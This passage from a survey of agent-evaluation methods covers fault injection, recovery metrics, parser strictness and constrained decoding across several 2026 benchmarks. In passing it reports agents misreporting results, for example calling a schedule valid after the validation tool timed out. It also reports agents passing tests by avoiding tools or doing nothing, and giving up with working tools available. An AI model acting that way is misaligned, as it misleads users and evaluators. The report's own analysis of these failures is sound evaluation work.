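Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 are stronger than the two small Llama models but recovered no better. They succeeded in 81% and 78% of clean runs, but with naive retry their conditional recovery was 21% and 22%. The harness may have given them little chance to check before resending. In the main study, the fault raised the average number of tool calls per run from 1.54 to 2.40, but the average number of model calls only from 2.04 to 2.32. This suggests that the harness resent many of the requests without calling the model.

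### Faults before, during and after the write

Sah and colleagues then moved the fault. A failure before the write leaves the service unchanged, so resending is safe. A failure during the write leaves the work half done. A failure after the write is the lost acknowledgement. They tested all three on four workflows with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, and added a method that checks whether the change has happened before it retries. Conditional recovery was:

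| Method | Before the write | During the write | After the write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 77.17% | 0% | 43.13% |
| Idempotency keys | 77.42% | 0% | 45.98% |
| Local log of the agent's own calls | 76.68% | 0% | 45.57% |
| Check, then retry | 76.92% | 25.89% | 75.00% |

Checking helped a great deal when the fault came after the write, but the choice of method hardly mattered for earlier faults. All four methods would therefore have scored about the same on a test with only early faults.

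When the interruption came during the write, the only successes came from checking the state, and only on the workflow that replaces a running service with a new version. The check found the new version in place, and the agent redirected traffic to it. On the Git workflow, the interrupted command left a lock file that blocked later commands. On the storage workflow, the check didn't show the half-finished upload, so the agent uploaded the file again. Sah and colleagues conclude that seeing the state is not enough if the agent has no permitted way to repair it. A score of 0% here may therefore reflect the available tools more than the agent's judgement.

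An agent can also pass the lost-acknowledgement test by doing nothing. In a separate test of the checking method, there was no way to find out in seven workflows whether the write had happened, so the method didn't resend. This counted as recovery every time because the write had always succeeded in that test. An agent that never resends would do equally well, but it would fail whenever a request was lost before the write. The checking method did recover from early faults about as often as naive retry, which suggests that it could distinguish the two kinds of error. A stricter test would return the same error message in both cases, so that the agent could not use the message to decide whether to resend.

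### How conditional recovery can mislead

A single clean success doesn't prove that an agent can do a task reliably. Even a harmless fault can appear to cause failures, as in Kraishan's tests, because the agent might also have failed a repeat of the clean run. Adding a second clean run for each pair addresses this by showing how often clean successes repeat.

This problem is small in UndoBench's main study. Eight of the 12 workflows succeeded in all 240 of their clean runs, so chance cannot explain why some of them failed every time after a lost acknowledgement.

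Selection is a more serious problem when testers compare agents. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, and two agents both recover on 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones. The stronger agent can do every task when no fault occurs, so its conditional recovery is 60%. The weaker agent can do only the easy tasks, so its conditional recovery is 90%. The weaker agent appears far better at recovery, although the two are equally good, because its score excludes the hard tasks.

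To avoid this, a tester can compare agents only on pairs where both agents succeeded without a fault. Sah and colleagues did this to check the effect of fault timing. Over all 12 workflows, naive retry had a conditional recovery of 78.44% when the fault came before the write and 21.48% when it came after. On the 743 matched cases with a clean success in both experiments, the figures were 79.00% and 21.67%. The gap therefore comes from the timing of the fault, not from a different selection of runs.

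Their comparison of the two Llama models is looser and covers the ten workflows on which each model had at least ten clean successes. Conditional recovery was 44.50% for the 8B model and 54.17% for the 3B model, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from 27 points in favor of the 3B model to 8 points in favor of the 8B model.

If an agent never completes a task when no fault is injected, that task has no conditional recovery score. In UndoBench, the agents failed all 240 clean runs of a workflow that swaps one stored file for another, which would make its conditional recovery 0/0. The workflow still lowers the clean success rate and unconditional recovery, so testers should publish both alongside the conditional rate. The conditional rate also excludes faulted runs that succeed where the clean run failed. The main study had no such runs, but they made up 13 of the 595 successful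 faulted runs in the lost-acknowledgement test with Gemini and GLM-5.2.

Two runs with the same seed can still diverge, because models that run on a provider's servers can return different outputs for identical requests. In their test of early faults, Sah and colleagues checked the prompts up to the fault and found them identical in all 3,028 pairs with a clean success. The two runs in each pair were therefore comparable when the fault occurred, but later differences could come from chance as well as from the fault.

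### Replaying the same fault

Live tools add another source of variation, because a price or a search result may change between the two runs. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) addresses this by recording the clean run. It saves every tool response under the tool's name, arguments and call number. In the faulted run, it replays the saved responses and changes exactly one. The developer can then add a fix and run the agent a third time against the same fault.

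The match lasts only while the agent makes the same calls. Once it makes a different call, there is no saved response to replay, so its calls go to the live tools. *RITE* also starts agents from a recorded history, but AgentCheck lets each agent produce its own steps up to the fault.

Mazumder and Lia tested five combinations of model and harness on 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types. The number of passes ranged from 77 for Llama 3.3 70B to 105 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These counts include honest failures as well as recoveries, because an agent can pass the timeout scenarios by admitting that it has no answer.

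The third run is the more useful part of the design. Llama passed three of the ten timeout scenarios without a fix and all ten when the harness resent the failed call. In one scenario, a schedule-validation tool timed out, and the agent still reported that the schedule was valid. When the harness resent the call, the tool returned the actual result and the agent reported it.

The design makes resending look especially effective because the fault affects one numbered call, so the repeated call gets the correct response. Resending would not have helped if the tool had stayed broken. It also didn't help with outdated data, because an outdated value doesn't cause an error for the harness to react to. Llama passed four of ten of those scenarios without resending and three with it. Combining all the fixes gave six passes on timeouts, fewer than resending alone, so developers need to test each combination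 as well as each fix.

### Comparing frameworks and model sizes

Conditional recovery requires a clear pass or fail. When a judge grades answers on a scale, a tester can instead divide an agent's score with faults by its score without them. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues used this ratio in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) to compare two model sizes, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting agents to tools.

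Iannillo and colleagues ran each model in three frameworks on 25 tasks, with three seeds and three conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs. The agent called its tools directly in the first condition, through fault-injection software that left the calls unchanged in the second, and through the same software with faults injected in the third. They used the second condition to check whether the software itself affected the agent, and found no sign that it did.

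To choose a realistic mix of faults, the researchers classified 57,240 discussions from the public code repositories of MCP tools. About 91% of the faults in the mix are permanent. They note that people are more likely to report persistent problems, so the mix is a stress test, not an estimate of the faults agents usually meet.

The average task score fell from 8.08 out of 10 on clean runs to 3.23 under faults. The share of its clean score that a model kept did not differ detectably between the two model sizes (p = 0.96), but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.39 to 0.37. Scores under faults were about 40% of clean scores overall, so this interval includes differences large enough to matter. The paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", is therefore stronger than the evidence supports.

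The evidence that the framework matters is also weak. Agents in the LangChain framework lost the least under faults. Agents in a framework that plans several calls at a time lost 0.93 points more (interval 0.01 to 1.86), but they also met an average of 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 for LangChain. Their larger loss may therefore come from meeting more faults rather than handling each one worse.

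An agent that avoids its tools can look resistant to tool faults. In 55 of the 450 runs in the fault condition (12.2%), the agent encountered no fault. In 17 of these, it made no tool calls and still gave a plausible answer. One agent did every unit conversion from memory instead of using the tool it was supposed to use, and the judge gave it 9.8 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for its use of tools. Excluding the 55 runs increases the drop in the average score from 60% to 67%.

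### Recovery advice and the extra turn

Developers often try to improve recovery by telling the agent what to do after an error. This message also gives the agent another turn, which may help regardless of what the message contains. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) separates the effect of the message's content from the effect of the extra turn. The agents work in a real but isolated installation of GitLab, a service for storing code and tracking problems, called issues. They have to read some files, check the existing issues, create one new issue, write a report and verify the result. The prompt supplies the exact text of the issue and the report, so the test doesn't depend on how well the agent writes.

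Gupta scores the final state and full success separately. The final state is correct if the new issue and report are right and everything else is unchanged. For full success, the agent must also do the required reading and checks and write a final message in a fixed format. In the main experiment, 318 of 1,879 runs reached the correct state without full success. All 318 lacked a valid final message, and in 311 the agent had also skipped required reading.

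The choice between the two scores affects which agents count as able to do the task. With the neutral message described below, GPT-4.1 reached the correct state in all 32 clean runs with a known result but achieved full success in only 17. Conditional recovery based on full success would exclude almost half of its runs, even though the agent created the right issue and report in every one.

When an agent tried to finish with something missing, the harness could reject the ending and offer one more turn. In one condition, the message neutrally told the agent to take another turn. In the other, it listed the unfinished steps and gave advice, which ended "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete." The results for full success were:

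| Model | Neutral message | Advice | Paired difference (points) | Range allowing for missing results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 142 of 216 | 124 of 216 | −8.33 | −8.33 (none missing) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 104 of 212 | 101 of 210 | 0.00 | −3.24 to +1.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67 of 200 | 73 of 198 | +1.06 | −4.63 to +11.11 |

In 20 pairs, GPT-4o mini succeeded with the neutral message but failed with the advice, and in two pairs the reverse happened. All 20 failures involved rate limits that would have cleared within five seconds. After receiving the advice, the agent still had all its tools but made no further calls and reported that the task was incomplete. The instruction to report blocked steps may have caused this, but Gupta changed several parts of the message at once. The nine tasks are variants of only three incidents. A permutation test gives p = 0.016 if all nine tasks are independent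 and p = 0.25 if only the three incidents are, so the harm may not carry over to other tasks.

An earlier experiment shows why the neutral message matters. Out of 144 runs in each condition, GPT-4o mini had full success in 44 with no late message, 72 when the harness made one automatic retry, 93 with a neutral message and 89 with advice. The advice appears to raise success by 31 percentage points compared with no message, but it lowers success by almost 3 points compared with the neutral message. Much of the apparent gain also didn't come from repairing the work. For 26 of the 49 extra successes with the neutral message, the final state was already correct in the paired run without it, and the agent had only completed the missing procedure or final message.

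GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model, had a similar problem. In a separate experiment, the service rejected its first three attempts to write. The model succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with the neutral message and in none of 36 with the advice.

### Tests that every agent passes or none does

Gupta later revised the recovery policy so that the harness dealt with more faults automatically. The new advice also passed on information that the harness had and the agent lacked, such as the number of an issue whose confirmation had not reached the agent. Each condition had 96 planned runs, of which 12 were impossible to complete because the agent had lost its permissions. The highest possible score was therefore 84:

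| Model | Automatic recovery only | With neutral message | With advice and information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 67 | 72 | 82 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 83 (one result unknown) | 83 (one result unknown) | 84 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84 | 84 | 84 |

The counts are the number of runs that ended in a correct final state. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 completed every recoverable run with a known result, even without a message, so the test can't show which of them recovers better or whether the advice would help either model on harder tasks.

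The harness also accounts for part of their high scores. In each condition it made 60 automatic retries, which dealt with the rate limits, false verification results and rejected writes before any message was needed. With these retries, GPT-6.1 Sol completed all 12 rejected-write runs in each condition, compared with 17 of 36 under the neutral message in the earlier experiment. The tasks were not all the same, but the gap is a reason not to treat either figure as the model's own recovery rate.

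Another set of GitLab tasks had the opposite problem. The issue and the report depended on each other, so the agent couldn't work on one while the other was blocked. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both set to low reasoning effort, completed all 12 of their clean runs but none of their 12 runs with rejected writes, so their conditional recovery was 0%.

Gupta then found that the intended solution was impossible, because the service rejected the first three writes and the harness allowed only three attempts at the same call. Gupta raised the limit to four and confirmed that a script with no language model could now complete the tasks. Both models still scored 0 of 12. They stopped after two or three rejections, although the fourth write would have succeeded. The scripted run rules out the harness's retry limit as the reason for this second set of failures.

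## Testing recovery from formatting errors

The river agent's August request contains a formatting error, a date in a rejected format. Errors like this are easy to count because a program either accepts an output or rejects it. But they include four different situations, some of which test whether the agent follows formatting instructions rather than whether it can recover.

| Case | Example on the river task | What it tests |
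|---|---|---|
| Unreadable call | The August request lacks a closing bracket, so the harness can't run it | Instruction-following at first, then recovery if the agent sees an error |
| Invalid arguments | The request is readable but gives the month as "August" instead of "2025-08" | The same |
| Data in an unexpected format | The API starts returning metres instead of feet | Noticing the change and recovering from it |
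| Right result in the wrong format | The agent names the right days in a sentence, but the user asked for JSON, a format for structured data | Instruction-following |

The first two cases test recovery only if the agent receives an error message and another turn. Testers usually check the fourth case once, at the end of a run, as AgentFaultBench does with its required JSON message.

In the third case, the tool causes the problem. If the API renames a field, the agent's program may stop with an error. But if the API switches from feet to metres, there may be no error, and the agent will still apply its feet-to-metres conversion, turning a baseline of 2.14 metres into 0.65. To detect a silent fault like this, the agent needs visible evidence of the change, such as a unit label.

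It is hard to compare how well agents recover from their own mistakes, because a careful agent makes fewer mistakes and those may be harder to fix. *CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by giving every model the same recorded histories. Some end with a wrong call, which the model has to recognise and correct. Others end with a tool failure, such as a timeout, after which the model should retry a few times and then skip the step or ask the user for help. Some contain no error, to check for false alarms. Formatting errors tend to be easier to notice than an unsuitable choice of tool, because wrong arguments usually trigger an error message, while an unsuitable tool often returns a normal-looking result.

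GPT-4o had the highest overall score of the 14 models, at 69.0 out of 100, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 65.2. But GPT-4o scored only 21.0 for retrying, compared with Llama's 63.1. Retrying counts for 5% of the total, while skipping or stopping counts for 45%. Weighting the four parts equally would put Llama ahead, with about 66 to GPT-4o's 60. The ranking is of historical interest because the models date from 2024, but it shows why the separate scores are more useful than the total.

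### Validity before and after correction

The share of outputs that are valid at the first attempt measures instruction-following. The share that are valid after a fixed number of corrections also reflects recovery. To isolate recovery, a tester can calculate what share of the invalid outputs became valid:

$$\text{repair rate} = \frac{v_k - v_0}{1 - v_0},$$

where *v*<sub>0</sub> is the share valid at the first attempt and *v*<sub>k</sub> the share valid after up to *k* corrections.

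The tester also has to check whether the repaired output has the right content. Suppose the agent requests the reading for 9 August as "9/8/2025" and the API returns an error specifying year-month-day order. Both 2025-08-09 and 2025-09-08 are valid corrections of the format, but the second fetches the reading for 8 September.

In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) measured the validity of output from nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026. The models answered questions in three stages: identifying the people or things involved, collecting facts and writing an answer. The prompt at each stage included a schema, a formal description of the required fields and permitted values. A program checked the output, and if it failed, the model received the error message and could retry up to three times.

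Of 2,896 first attempts, 2,192 (75.7%) were valid. After the corrections, 2,871 (99.1%) were valid, so the models repaired 679 (96%) of the 704 invalid outputs. Most of the invalid first attempts came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which produced no valid outputs in its 475 first attempts. For the other eight models combined, 90.5% of first attempts were valid.

Haiku had put its JSON inside a code fence, a pair of markers used to display code, and the checker rejected it every time. The fence often hid another error. Across all models and attempts, 681 outputs had a fence, and only 327 of them (48%) were valid once Verma removed it. Most of the others contained text that was too long. The error message mentioned only the unreadable JSON, so the model got no feedback about length until it had dropped the fence.

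In 24 cases, Haiku never produced a valid output, and its final text was over the length limit. In 23 of them, it received the length error only once before its attempts ran out. A checker that removed the fence and reported the remaining errors would have given it more chances to shorten the text, but Verma did not test whether this would have helped.

Models that produce valid output at similar rates can also need different fixes. GPT-4o mini failed in 13.6% of attempts, mostly by breaking the rules for writing identifiers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 15.7%, mostly by exceeding length limits, and GPT-4o failed in 16.0%, mostly by returning the schema itself instead of filling it in. When Verma rechecked Sonnet's 178 outputs, unchanged, against higher length limits, failures fell from 28 to 10.

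The prompt left out one rule, which models could learn only from the error message. Breaking it on the first attempt was therefore not a failure to follow instructions. GPT-4o mini's one incomplete run failed on this rule.

Verma checked only whether outputs fit the schema, so the 99.1% includes any output that met a length limit by leaving out an important fact.

### Correct calls that a strict parser rejects

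A parser is the program that finds the tool call in the model's text. If it is written for a different format from the one the model uses, it may report that the model made no call. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (Wang and Sang, 2026) demonstrated this with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 100 simple tasks from BFCL. The model scored zero, which makes it look completely unable to choose a tool or fill in its arguments.

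They then regraded the same 100 responses with a more lenient parser, which searched the text for a JSON call and had no access to the correct answers:

| Result of regrading | Responses |
|---|---|
| Correct call | 92 |
| Readable but incorrect call | 5 |
| No readable call | 3 |

Formatting alone therefore caused 92 of the 100 failures. The model didn't generate any new text, so the whole difference comes from the grading. Hiding the correct answers from the lenient parser matters because the parser could otherwise correct a response's content as well as its format.

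To fix the problem in live runs, Wang and Sang had to replace both the parser and the template that specifies the call format for the model. Of 200 test requests, none were readable after they replaced only one, and 196 were readable after they replaced both. With both replaced, the agent ran tools in 98 of 100 multi-turn tasks but solved only 19, so most of those tasks also had some other problem. On 115 τ-bench shop tasks, the number in which the agent ran a tool rose from 0 to 103, but the number solved only from 7 to 10. The original seven passed without any tool calls, presumably because the correct result was an unchanged database.

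A parser mismatch can also hide differences between models. In a test with programming problems, the software reported no calls from any of five Qwen2.5-Coder models. But the number of responses that appeared to contain a call rose from 0 out of 100 for the smallest model to 80 for the largest.

Shahriar and Mastoi (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Generation*, checked each part of a call separately. They collected 1,000 responses from five models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Only five responses were valid JSON as written, but 268 contained a correct call once a program had removed code fences and surrounding text. Two of the models, each tested on 100 requests, gave these results:

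| Responses that passed each check | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON as written | 0 | 0 |
| Readable after cleaning | 82 | 75 |
| Right tool as well | 75 | 75 |
| All required arguments as well | 72 | 75 |
| Right values as well | 72 | 75 |

A strict parser would give both models zero. After their output is cleaned, the models have similar totals but fail for different reasons. All 25 of the larger model's failures were responses that still could not be parsed, while 10 of the smaller model's 28 failures had the wrong tool or a missing argument. Even with cleaning, the scoring was too strict for the larger model. It failed all 20 weather requests, and Shahriar and Mastoi read the responses and found that the formatting was at fault.

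*AgentRobustBench* (2026), a test of tool-using agents, tries to parse tool calls in several formats. It records any call it still can't parse as omitted, so a remaining formatting error looks like a decision not to act.

Strict grading can have the same effect on final answers. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that Phi-4-Reasoning scored 30.3% on a set of science questions under strict grading and 84.9% under lenient grading. On school mathematics problems, the scores were 4.2% and 45.4%. The lenient grader searched the whole response for a likely answer, so it may have accepted answers that the model had considered and rejected. The mathematics responses were limited to 512 tokens and averaged about 2,000 characters, so many were probably cut off before the final answer. The gap between the strict and lenient scores is therefore only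 a rough estimate of how many correct answers were in the wrong format.

### When software prevents or repairs the error

During generation, constrained decoding blocks any token that would break the required format. Every completed output therefore has a valid format on the first attempt, leaving no formatting errors for the model to recover from.

Constrained decoding helps testers measure tool choice without interference from formatting errors. *XGrammar-2* (2026), which describes software for constrained decoding, reports BFCL v3 results with and without the constraint. Without it, formatting errors put Llama 3.1 70B, which made correct calls in 45.6% of tests, behind the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, at 59.5%. With it, the larger model scored 86.4% and the smaller one 80.9%.

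A valid tool call can still be wrong. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) found that constrained decoding made all outputs valid for five models with up to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. However, when a task required a web search and an email, Qwen3-0.6B still requested only the search. Llama 3.2 1B requested both, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Llama got full marks because the scoring checked only that the required arguments were present. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that constrained decoding did not change the accuracy of Llama and Mistral models whose calls were already valid.

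Constrained decoding can change the model's actions as well as the format of its output. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that if the model may write only the name of an available tool, it has to call one, even when calling none is correct. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes how a schema can block the tags that a model needs to start a tool call. In Wang and Sang's programming test, however, a constraint improved the results. Without it, Llama 3.1 8B wrote calls to the function it was supposed to write instead of the tool for testing it in 22 cases. The constraint prevented this mistake in all of them, and the number of problems solved rose from 44 to 61 out of 100.

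A harness can also repair calls after the model writes them. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (Zhe, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that checks each call for missing required arguments, wrong data types and values outside a fixed list before running it. If a call fails the check, the harness first tries simple edits, such as deleting an unexpected argument. If those don't work, it asks the model to correct the call. It allows up to five repairs per task. The checks and repairs don't appear in the main conversation.

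With this harness, Qwen2.5-7B completed 49.5% of the solvable tasks in StableToolBench, a set of simulated tool-use tasks, compared with 12.2% under a method that searches through possible sequences of calls. Repair explains only part of the gain, because the harness also controlled which tools the model could use at each stage. Zhe and colleagues turned off repair alone on three test sets, and success fell on all three.

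To measure recovery with such a harness, a tester needs to log every original call, its error, and whether the software or the model corrected it. Even then, the model is answering a specific request to fix one call, which is easier than noticing an error during a long task.

### The same error delivered in different ways

The way a harness reports an error can determine whether the agent recovers. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, a study from November 2026, distinguish four kinds of error by the action they require:

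| Kind of error | Example on the river task | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | The API is busy | Repeat the same call |
| Fixable | The API says that the date must start with the year | Correct the call and try again |
| Unrecoverable | The API refuses access without a password | Stop and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | The API finds no data for August | Depends on the context |

They built 60 scenarios in which a call to look something up fails. In some versions, the error stayed in the tool's result. In others, the harness removed the failed call and described it in a note added to the user's message. Each version came with or without a sentence of guidance. For fixable errors, the guidance told the model to "call the tool again with the corrected value". Four of the models corrected fixable errors this often:

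| Model | Error in tool result | Error in note | Tool result with guidance | Note with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 92% | 93% | 100% |

Depending on the harness, a tester could conclude that Qwen3-8B almost never recovers from an invalid argument or that it almost always does. Even without guidance, the note raised the model's score from 2% to 95%. Scores with guidance are weaker evidence of independent recovery, because the guidance tells the model what to do.

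The method that works best for reporting fixable errors can work badly for unrecoverable ones. Qwen2.5-7B always stopped when an unrecoverable error appeared in a tool result, but only 30% of the time when it appeared in a note without guidance. Llama 3.1 8B almost never stopped in either case. Telling Llama not to call any tool again had no effect, but it stopped in 59 of 60 cases when a new user message followed the failed call.

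Woo and colleagues tested this further with 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. They kept the note and its guidance the same, but either replaced the failed call with the note or added the note after the call in a new user message. Putting it in a new message raised the share of correct responses by 3.9 percentage points among the smaller models and 5.3 among the larger ones. Nearly all of the gain came from two Llama models. Llama 3.3 70B correctly stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors with no note, 2% when the note replaced the failed call and 100% when it followed the call.

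They then built this method into the harness, the software that runs the model, which had to identify the type of error itself. On ToolMaze's explicit errors, the method raised success by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. The harness gave the correct guidance for only 29.8% of the errors and no guidance for most of the others. When a different harness gave the models the exact type of fault, success rose by another 17 to 19 points.

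The method made no measurable difference on Kraishan's 24 tasks, with changes of −1.1 and +0.5 points for explicit errors. Woo and colleagues suggest that correcting one step may not change the final state of a long task. The software also treated a missing tool as ambiguous and gave no guidance for it. A missing tool was the only fault that clearly reduced recovery in Kraishan's results, so the method did not help where agents had the most room to improve.

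The scoring rules can also favor one harness over another. ToolMaze counts a run with a transient fault as successful only if the model itself calls the failed tool at least twice. If the harness retries the tool automatically instead, the run fails even when the retry gets the right data.

Even without injected faults, Llama 3.3 70B passed 82% of ToolMaze runs with Woo and colleagues' software and 24% with llama.cpp, a widely used alternative. In a separate coding test, Qwen3-32B had trouble copying an unusual character in a file path. In one program, the tool call broke off and the agent treated the fragment as its final answer. In llama.cpp, constrained decoding kept the call valid but left the character out, so the agent requested the wrong path. Because a recovery score depends on how the harness reports errors, testers should publish the exact error messages, where they appear, whether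 failed calls stay in the history and how many retries the agent gets.

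## Combining the three measurements in one evaluation

The tests described so far used different tasks, models and harnesses, so a developer can't compare a planning score from one with a recovery score from another. Measuring all three abilities on the same tasks avoids this problem. A tester can either label each task with the ability it mainly needs and average the results under each label, or run the same task several times and remove a different difficulty each time.

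### Seven scores from one set of tasks

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) labels its 467 tasks, which take place in 13 simulated services. Each task begins like a support request, with a call that has just failed, its error message and a job to finish. A single subtask makes up each of 241 tasks, and the other 226 build on up to 20 subtasks in the same service. All five authors work at Postman, whose website hosts the benchmark's leaderboard.

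Nineteen models attempted every task five times. Leaving out 18 chains that no model passed, the results were:

| Capability | What the tasks test | Runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Multistep execution | Carrying state from call to call | 92.6% |
| Schema repair | Correcting a rejected request | 92.0% |
| Statefulness | Confirming that a change took effect | 90.8% |
| Pagination | Reading a list to its last page | 89.6% |
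| Error recovery | Waiting and retrying | 89.3% |
| Authentication | Renewing an expired login partway through | 86.1% |
| Discovery | Choosing among look-alikes | 80.5% |

The category names can be misleading, since "multistep execution" comes closest to state persistence, while "statefulness" means checking that a write worked. Schema repair, error recovery and authentication all involve recovery, and no category isolates planning. Each chain counts under only one capability, even though a long chain labelled "error recovery" can fail because the agent lost a value. The scores therefore describe kinds of task better than they describe separate abilities.

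### A planted value with a traceable source

The grading is more informative than the labels. In one task, a nightly download fails because a login token has expired. The agent has to renew the token, fetch a live reading and report it with its reference identifier. The service returns that reading at only one address, and only after the agent renews the token. An outdated address returns different numbers, and a summary page returns a rounded version of the reading.

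A run must pass both a state check and an answer check. The state check looks for the planted value in the agent's final workspace and traces it back to the response it should have come from. The answer check compares the agent's final answer with the correct one field by field, ignoring harmless differences such as the comma in 48,210. Most tasks use both checks, but 28 of the single-subtask tasks have no planted value to trace.

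The random amount added to the river's readings serves a similar purpose, because the agent can't know the baseline in advance. Tracing adds evidence about where the agent got the value. If the agent found 2.14 in a file left over from another run, checking only the value would miss the problem, but a trace would reveal it.

To validate the tasks, Wan and colleagues first tested each grader without a model. An empty submission had to fail, the reference solution had to pass, and the same solution with corrupted evidence had to fail. A model weaker than the one that wrote the tasks then had to solve each subtask in at least three of ten attempts. Finally, they replayed the reference solution for each chain and, where the last subtask depended on earlier ones, confirmed that doing it alone would fail.

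A reviewer who then attacked the finished grader still found six flaws. In one task, an agent could guess the address of the final value and skip the rest of the chain. In another, the grader rejected a correct solution because it expected the wrong success code. Wan and colleagues fixed all six, but a single review may have missed others. Models from one developer generated the tasks and tested whether they were solvable, which could favor that developer's models in the ranking.

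Another weakness is that the graders for the 18 chains no model passed check intermediate steps that the short instructions don't mention. The reference solutions pass, so the tasks are possible, but Wan and colleagues leave open whether the models failed because they lacked the ability or because the instructions left out information they needed.

### Why twenty subtasks are fewer than they seem

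The models passed 92.9% of runs with one subtask. With 20 subtasks, they passed 60.9% of all runs, or 74.4% excluding the chains that no model passed. GPT-5.5 scored highest on the full set of 20-subtask chains, at 72.7%. Because there are only eleven of these chains, its 90% confidence interval is wide, from 45.5% to 90.9%, and the models' intervals all overlap one another.

Multiplying the success rates on the individual subtasks predicts a pass rate of 41.4% on the 20-subtask chains, 33 points below the actual 74.4%. The gap is weak evidence that agents correct their own mistakes, because the grader checks only the last subtask and the few earlier steps it depends on. Successful runs took a median of 14 calls for the 20 subtasks. The agents could skip much of the chain, so its length overstates how much state they had to carry. Wan and colleagues suggest that the gap also arises because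 success is correlated within a service, so a model that handles the early subtasks tends to handle the later ones.

In 169 (77%) of the 219 failures on the long chains that at least one model passed, the agent left the service in the correct state and failed only the answer check. End-state grading would have counted these runs as successes. But 167 of them came from two chains, so they don't show that agents generally fail to give the correct answer at the end of a long task.

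Consistency separated the models much better than the long chains did. With five attempts per task, each model solved between 85% and 92% of all tasks at least once, but the share solved in all five attempts ranged from 42% to 86%. With only one run per task, a tester would therefore not know whether a model failed because it lacked an ability or because it applied that ability unreliably.

### Removing one difficulty at a time

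In *LUMINA*, Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026) varied the help an agent received while keeping the task the same. Their agents played three simple games: deleting items from a list, searching a tree and crossing a grid. Because software can calculate the best move at any point in these games, the researchers could give the agent its next move, a correct description of the current state, or both. In some conditions they also deleted the history and left only the description of the state.

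The effect of each kind of help depended on the game. For the Qwen3 models, the state description helped most in the tree search, where the agent has to remember which branches it has explored. It made little difference on the grid, but the hints about the next move helped there. Deleting the history helped the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters but harmed those with 14 and 32 billion.

The state description reflects what the agent has done, including its mistakes. If the agent has walked into the wrong corner, the description places it in that corner. Otherwise, the description could correct a bad plan, and the tester would attribute the improvement to better memory.

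*LUMINA* injected no faults. *ResiliBench* (Ao, Min and colleagues) gave plans to agents whose tools worked only 80% of the time. Across seven models, the plans raised average success from 51.4% to 62.1%. Both averages were measured with unreliable tools, so they don't show whether a plan helps more when tools are unreliable than when they are reliable.

The same test included plans with deliberate errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 60.1% with a good plan and 20.0% with a flawed one. GPT-4o mini dropped only from 67.7% to 62.2%, still above the 50.5% it scored with no plan. A written plan may help partly by naming the right tools. A tester can isolate the effect of knowing the order by giving the group without a plan the same tool names in alphabetical order.

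### Eight conditions on the river task

A complete design varies whether the harness supplies the plan, whether it supplies the current state, and whether a tool fails, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions. It uses the two-year river task from the persistence tests, where the agent judges the second year against the first year's baseline.

- With the plan supplied, the agent receives all the steps in order. Otherwise it receives the tool names in alphabetical order.
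- With the state supplied, the harness displays the agent's own results under clear names before each step. An agent that averaged January alone sees its wrong baseline of 2.60 metres, so the display doesn't correct its plan. Otherwise the agent has to find its results in the history.
- With the fault, the API reports that it is busy when the agent first requests the second year's August readings. A repeated request works, and the harness doesn't send one by itself.

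As before, the tester randomises the first year's readings, blocks access to them before the second year, and checks the threshold as well as the dates. In the second year, the day at 3.30 metres now falls in August, so a wrong baseline and missing readings can both affect the answer.

Suppose that 400 runs in each condition give these invented success rates:

| Plan | State | No fault | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
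| Supplied | Supplied | 96% | 84% |
| Supplied | Not supplied | 88% | 72% |
| Not supplied | Supplied | 80% | 56% |
| Not supplied | Not supplied | 72% | 44% |

The effect of each choice is the average of the four conditions that include it minus the average of the four that don't:

$$\text{plan} = \frac{96+84+88+72}{4} - \frac{80+56+72+44}{4} = 85 - 63 = 22,$$

$$\text{state} = \frac{96+84+80+56}{4} - \frac{88+72+72+44}{4} = 79 - 69 = 10,$$

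$$\text{fault} = \frac{84+72+56+44}{4} - \frac{96+88+80+72}{4} = 64 - 84 = -20.$$

Supplying the plan adds 22 points, supplying the state adds 10, and the fault subtracts 20. A developer who could improve only one thing would choose this agent's planning. The 4% of runs that fail even with all the help and no fault must fail for some other reason, such as arithmetic or formatting errors.

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. With the plan supplied, the fault lowers the average from 92% to 78%, a loss of 14 points. Without the plan, it lowers the average from 76% to 50%, a loss of 26 points. The interaction between planning and the fault is the difference between these losses, 12 points.

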